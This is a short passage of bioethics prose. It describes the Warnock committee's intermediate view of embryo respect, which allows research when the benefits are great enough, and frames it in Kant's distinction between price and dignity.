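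The Warnock committee's view that embryos deserve some respect, but less than persons do, is probably the most common, and it avoids these difficulties. It also lets researchers use embryos when the benefits are great enough. In Kant's terms, an embryo would then have a price, perhaps a very high one, but not dignity.
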